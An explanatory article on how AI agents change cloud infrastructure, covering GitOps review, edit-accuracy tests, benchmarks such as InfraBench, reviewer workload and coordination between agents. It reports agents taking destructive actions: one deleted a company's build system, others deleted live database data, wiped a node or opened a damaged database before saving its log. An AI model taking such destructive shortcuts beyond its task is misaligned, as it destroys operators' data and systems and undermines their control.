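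Finally, someone other than the agent has to read the edit. A second AI model might catch some mistakes, but it may overlook the same things as the first. An organisation with a two-person rule should decide whether the engineer who gave the agent its task may approve the result. If so, only one person has looked at the change, although the record shows two accounts. That person should read the edit as well as the agent's explanation, since the two may not match.

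### Helix's lost build system

According to HelixML's account, someone at the company gave Claude Code kubectl access to the production cluster while waiting to take off from Heathrow. By the time the plane reached 10,000 feet, the company's build system, Drone, was gone. Rebuilding it took half the flight, and colleagues had to send passwords and keys over WhatsApp.

The company then gave an agent access to its Git repository instead of the cluster. At 4 a.m. one day, an alert warned that Drone's disk was 91.5% full and would run out of space within four days. The agent found the disk size setting, read the storage system's documentation to confirm that the disk could grow while in use, and opened a pull request that changed `8Gi` to `20Gi`. The author merged it, Flux applied it, and the disk was soon 37% full.

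The agent also warned that Helm might not resize an existing disk, and it included a kubectl command in the pull request as a fallback. This was helpful, but a reviewer should treat such a command as a separate request, because anyone who pastes it into a terminal runs it with their own credentials and bypasses the repository.

HelixML argues that the credential that lets an agent resize a disk also lets it delete a namespace. This is true of the broad access the author had granted, but Kubernetes can let an account edit an object without letting it delete that object. A narrower credential might therefore also have prevented Drone's deletion. Deletion is still possible under the new arrangement, since the agent can propose removing Drone's lines and a merge would delete Drone if pruning were on, so the protection comes from the person who reads the pull request.

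The author plans to let pull requests that touch only a disk's size merge automatically after about 50 correct disk changes. The rule should check the value as well as the field, because a change from 20 to 20,000 gigabytes also touches only the size.

The account describes one accident and one successful repair, and HelixML sells the agent software that made the repair. It shows that the arrangement can work for a one-line edit with four days to spare.

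### How the agent writes the edit

An agent that chooses the right value can still damage the file while editing it. Davineni tested this with 83 small edits to Kubernetes files, each repeated five times, for 415 runs per method. The correct edit replaced one line, which a pull request would show as one line removed and one added.

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the smaller of the two models, usually altered unrelated lines when asked to rewrite the whole file. Its edits averaged 921 changed lines, so a reviewer would have had to find the intended change among hundreds of others. Claude Sonnet 5 was wrong in only 10 of the 415 runs, but these failures were unpredictable. On six of the 83 edits, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, for example by dropping the setting it was supposed to change.

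Davineni also asked the models to write only the line-by-line difference, or diff. A strict tool rejected nearly all of Sonnet's diffs, mostly because the line numbers were wrong. A more tolerant tool applied 96% of them, but 14% of those it applied gave the wrong result with no error message.

KubeAstra avoids these problems by having ordinary code, rather than the model, edit the file. The model supplies only the object, the field and the new value, for example "deployment `checkout`, memory limit, 1,024 megabytes". The code finds the existing value and replaces only those characters. If it finds no match, or several it cannot choose between, it makes no edit. This method was correct in all 415 runs, as expected from its design.

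About 80 of the 83 edits were in a single file, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other repositories. The method also handles only single values, not new databases or restructured networks. Where it applies, the reviewer gets a one-line edit that contains nothing unexpected, but still has to judge whether 1,024 is the right value.

### How well agents work with each interface

A safer interface is of limited use if agents perform badly with it. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, built four agents to manage virtual machines on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. One wrote Python programs that used Azure's library, one wrote shell commands, one wrote Terraform configuration, and one clicked through the web console. The tasks were to create machines, update them and report on them. These are the success rates:

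| Interface | Creating machines | Updating them | Monitoring them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python library | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| Command line | 100% | 67% | 80% |
| Terraform | 100% | 33% | 40% |
| Web console | 33% | 67% | 100% |

The command line was slightly quicker than Terraform at creating machines, at 1.6 steps on average against 2.0. The web agent needed 46.

There were only three update tasks. Two changed a running machine by attaching a disk or turning on start-up diagnostics. The third moved the machine to a cheaper type that Azure may reclaim at any time, which required destroying and rebuilding it. Terraform did best on the rebuild because the agent had to edit only one attribute and Terraform worked out the rest. It did worse on updates overall, partly because its record of the existing resources was too long for the model to read in full.

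The other agents failed the rebuild when they tried to save an image of the old machine. Terraform does not save one unless the configuration provides for it. Terraform's success may therefore hide the same danger as the edit that encrypted the shop's orders database, which replaced the database with a correctly configured one that had no data in it.

Terraform's poor result on monitoring is less worrying. Its configuration describes what should exist, so it is awkward to use for checking whether a machine is running. An agent can check that with a read-only command or a web page and still propose its changes as configuration.

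These results are now mainly of historical interest because three of the agents used a model based on GPT-4 and the web agent used GPT-4o. There were also only eleven tasks. *AliyunConsoleAgent* (2026) reports 76% end-to-end success for web agents that followed documented procedures in Alibaba's cloud, using leading models from June 2025 to January 2026. The tasks differ, but web agents have clearly improved a lot since the earlier result of 33%.

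*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 12 repair and set-up tasks, such as recovering a database and removing a crashed node from a cluster. The agents worked through a shell with full administrator rights. Claude Fable 5 did best, averaging 89.2% and completing 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly.

Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, but only 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last. For example, an agent might fix a network setting on the running machine without saving it, so the next restart would bring back the fault. A merged edit to the desired state avoids this particular mistake, because the new value is in the repository before it reaches the machine.

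The agents passed only 38.9% of the checks on cleaning up afterwards, though all of these checks came from two tasks. Some agents also took destructive shortcuts. One deleted live data from a database node, and another wiped a node to make it rejoin its cluster.

Investigating a fault could be destructive too. In 13 of the 18 combinations, an agent opened a damaged database before saving a copy of its log. Opening the database first can erase the evidence needed to recover the data. Read-only credentials for the cluster would not necessarily prevent this, since opening a file looks like reading it. Letting the agent examine a copy would be safer.

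InfraBench has no Terraform tasks, so it doesn't test whether the same models would do better by proposing configuration. The configuration language may also matter. *Codex CLI for Infrastructure as Code* (2026) cites a test by Pulumi, which sells a competitor to Terraform. GPT-5.2-Codex completed none of the five restructuring tasks in Terraform's language, but completed four of them when it used Pulumi and wrote the configuration in TypeScript, a general-purpose programming language. This is weak evidence because the test had only five tasks and Pulumi has a commercial interest in the result.

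### More changes than people can review

Agents can produce pull requests much faster than people can read them. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examines 349,156 GitHub pull requests that changed infrastructure code. The number with signs of an agent's work rose from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026, nearly a quarter of that month's total. Most of these were opened under a developer's name, with traces of the agent in the commits. The median pull request of this kind changed 302 lines, compared with 71 for one written by a person.

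In 2,645 pairs of pull requests matched by repository and date, agents and people introduced wasteful or fragile designs about equally often, in 10.4% and 10.3% of cases. The most common fault was failing to put the state file in shared storage, which also led to the loss of DataTalks.Club's course platform.

Reviewers also don't seem to favour agents. Within the same repository, they merged agents' pull requests less often than people's, by 4.0 percentage points when a developer submitted the agent's work and 10.4 points when it came openly from an agent. But merge rates don't measure how carefully anyone read the change.

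An organisation that wants a person to approve 50 changes needs 50 approvals, with or without pull requests. A pull request can at least wait until somebody has time to review it. The organisation could also cap how many pull requests an agent may have open at once, so that an agent at the limit has to get one merged or closed before proposing more.

Reviewers should also pay more attention to changes that broaden permissions or could destroy stored data. The agents broadened somebody's permissions in 24.1% of their additions to existing infrastructure. About a quarter of their migrations and removals might have destroyed stored data, though Barrak and colleagues call this estimate tentative. A program can detect many such changes in a computed plan and send them to an experienced engineer.

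HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform is the control plane for AI driven infrastructure* argues that reviewing changes by eye suited the speed at which people write them, and that organisations now need automated guardrails, which HashiCorp sells. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, forecast that agents would prepare a risk score and a recommendation for each human reviewer. A list of affected databases would also be useful, but a recommendation to approve is riskier because a busy reviewer may simply follow it.

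Long configuration changes are also hard to review. In KubeFM's *How to Govern AI-Generated Kubernetes Changes* (2026), the interviewer suggests that Kubernetes configuration changes don't get the scrutiny that application code does. This was a question's premise and not a finding, but it is plausible because a reviewer can't follow the logic of 300 lines of settings as they can with a program. The guest, engineer Mauricio Salatino, recommends splitting up the work and running generated configuration on a test cluster first. Some reviewers would still skim the configuration, as they do with commands. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

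### When a pull request takes too long

HelixML concedes that its arrangement would have been too slow if the disk had been 20 minutes from full instead of four days. It also found pull requests less useful for unfamiliar faults, where somebody has to read logs and inspect running programs.

An agent with read-only access can do much of that inspection. It can find the likely cause and prepare the edit before the on-call engineer reaches a keyboard. If the engineer then needs one minute to read a one-line change, the pull request adds little delay. Flux's usual wait of several minutes may matter more, but an engineer can avoid it by starting the update by hand.

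With automatic merging, changes don't wait for a person, because a reviewer approves a rule in advance instead of each change. For example, the shop might let an agent raise the checkout program's memory limit to at most 2,048 megabytes, no more than once a day. The reviewer should consider the worst outcome the rule permits, in this case a larger bill and perhaps a machine short of memory. A rule that let the agent delete old disks would need much more thought.

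A restart still doesn't fit into this arrangement. For that, the agent can request a named operation.

### Letting agents call the cloud directly

Some companies think agents should skip configuration files. Open Source Cloud, which sells hosting, argues that Terraform was designed for people who write files and read plans. An agent could instead call a tool named `create-database` and get back the address of a working database. Microsoft (2026) describes agents that turn a person's intent directly into validated actions, through either Terraform or calls to the cloud's API.

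Spacelift Intent, launched in October 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), is a product of this kind. A developer might ask it for a test system with two servers, a database and some storage. According to Spacelift's documentation, Intent looks up how to create these resources and checks the proposed operations against the organisation's policies. If the policies allow them, it carries them out with limited credentials and records the result. It uses Terraform's provider plugins, but there is no configuration file to review.

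The policies can also require a person to approve an operation before it runs. The reviewer would see something like the named operations described earlier, with a fixed action and specific values. But a policy applies to an operation based on its type and attributes, so it can allow or forbid deleting databases but can't account for whether a particular database is still in use.

Undoing a change also works differently, because there is no commit to revert. The user has to tell Intent to delete a resource or restore its earlier settings. The organisation can later export the resources to Terraform code, much as NSync takes changes made outside a configuration and writes them back into it.

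Spacelift calls infrastructure code combined with GitOps "unbeatable" for mission-critical work and offers Intent for prototypes, tests and less important applications. In *Spacelift adds open source AI vibecoding tool to provision infrastructure*, the company's research chief, Marcin Wyszynski, gives creating a database as an example of a suitable task. That is reasonable while the database is empty, but if the shop starts taking real orders in it, somebody has to notice that it has become critical and move it to infrastructure code and GitOps.

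In *Why I use infra code with agents*, from Infrastructure as Code, Kief Morris says he found it messy to give a coding agent direct access in a small personal project. The agent needed several tries to find a working command and casually wiped data and settings. He prefers to have agents edit infrastructure code, because each change then starts from something that already works and he can test it on a disposable copy of the system.

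Other designs fall in between. With Crossplane, an agent can submit a desired state to an API, which checks it against policies before storing it. This keeps the description and the controller but does not require a pull request. System Initiative, another infrastructure company, let an agent work in a simulated copy called a change set. According to *Collaborating with AI on Infrastructure, Safely*, the change set showed which resources the proposal would create, update or delete, and the proposal took effect only after a person or an automated check approved it.

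A change set was thus close to a computed plan. But the product did not sell, and according to Infrastructure as Code's *DevOps NoOps*, the company shut it down and turned to a command-line tool for coding agents. Morris's explanation is that customers had little reason to buy it, since developers still had to wait for infrastructure specialists. The product's failure is therefore not good evidence against reviewing simulated changes.

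### Two agents and one virtual machine

mkdev's *Terraform in the AI Agents Age* gives another reason to keep Terraform, which is that it locks its state file during a run, so that agents working on the same configuration do not collide. The lock covers only that file, though. It does not stop an agent that uses a different configuration or calls the cloud directly.

In Li and colleagues' main example, agent A wants to remove a virtual machine for good, while agent B wants to replace the same machine by deleting it and creating a new one. Each retries or adapts when the cloud reports an error, so the result depends on which deletion arrives first:

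| First deletion | What follows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A's | B's deletion fails. B sees that the machine is gone and creates the new one. | The machine exists, which A did not want |
| B's | A's deletion fails. B creates the new machine, and A tries again and deletes it. | There is no machine, which B did not want |

If two reviewers at the shop had approved these changes separately, each could have understood the request perfectly and still missed the conflict. The commands "delete the machine" and "delete the machine, then create it again" both look sensible. Written as desired states, one edit removes the machine's description and the other changes a setting that forces replacement. Git would probably report a conflict if both edits were to the same lines of one file, but not if the agents worked from separate repositories. Reviewing computed plans leaves the same gap, because Terraform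 rejects an outdated plan only when the other change went through the same state file.

CloudWeaver, designed by Li and colleagues, places a coordinator between the agents and the cloud. The coordinator keeps a map of the resources, their dependencies, and the changes under way. Each agent receives only the part relevant to its task. When an agent sends a request, CloudWeaver identifies the resources it would affect and locks them before passing the request on. For example, a request to delete a network would have to wait while another agent was creating a machine inside it. CloudWeaver is also designed to record the purpose of each operation.

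CloudWeaver also reserves limited capacity. Suppose a network has ten free addresses and two agents each request six machines. Either request would succeed alone, but together they need twelve addresses. CloudWeaver could admit the first request and hold or reject the second before the second agent creates any machines.

When CloudWeaver blocks a request, it tells the agent which resource is in dispute and what the other agent is trying to do. In the example, this information would matter more than the lock, because each lock covers a single cloud operation and A's deletion might still arrive after B deletes the old machine and before B creates the new one. Once CloudWeaver tells A that B is trying to replace the machine, A can stop retrying and ask a person which request should take priority.

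So far, Li and colleagues have reported one small trial, with six Azure operations from three sessions. The operations took 33.03 seconds one at a time and 18.33 seconds in parallel, but in the parallel run Azure rejected one because two agents were changing the same network. CloudWeaver completed all six in 25.55 seconds. The trial did not include the dispute over the virtual machine. CloudWeaver can coordinate only the requests that pass through it, so it cannot coordinate changes an engineer makes in the web console.

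The shop could get part of the benefit now by adding an automated check that searches all its repositories for other open requests affecting the same resource and lists them in the pull request. The two reviewers would then know to talk to each other.
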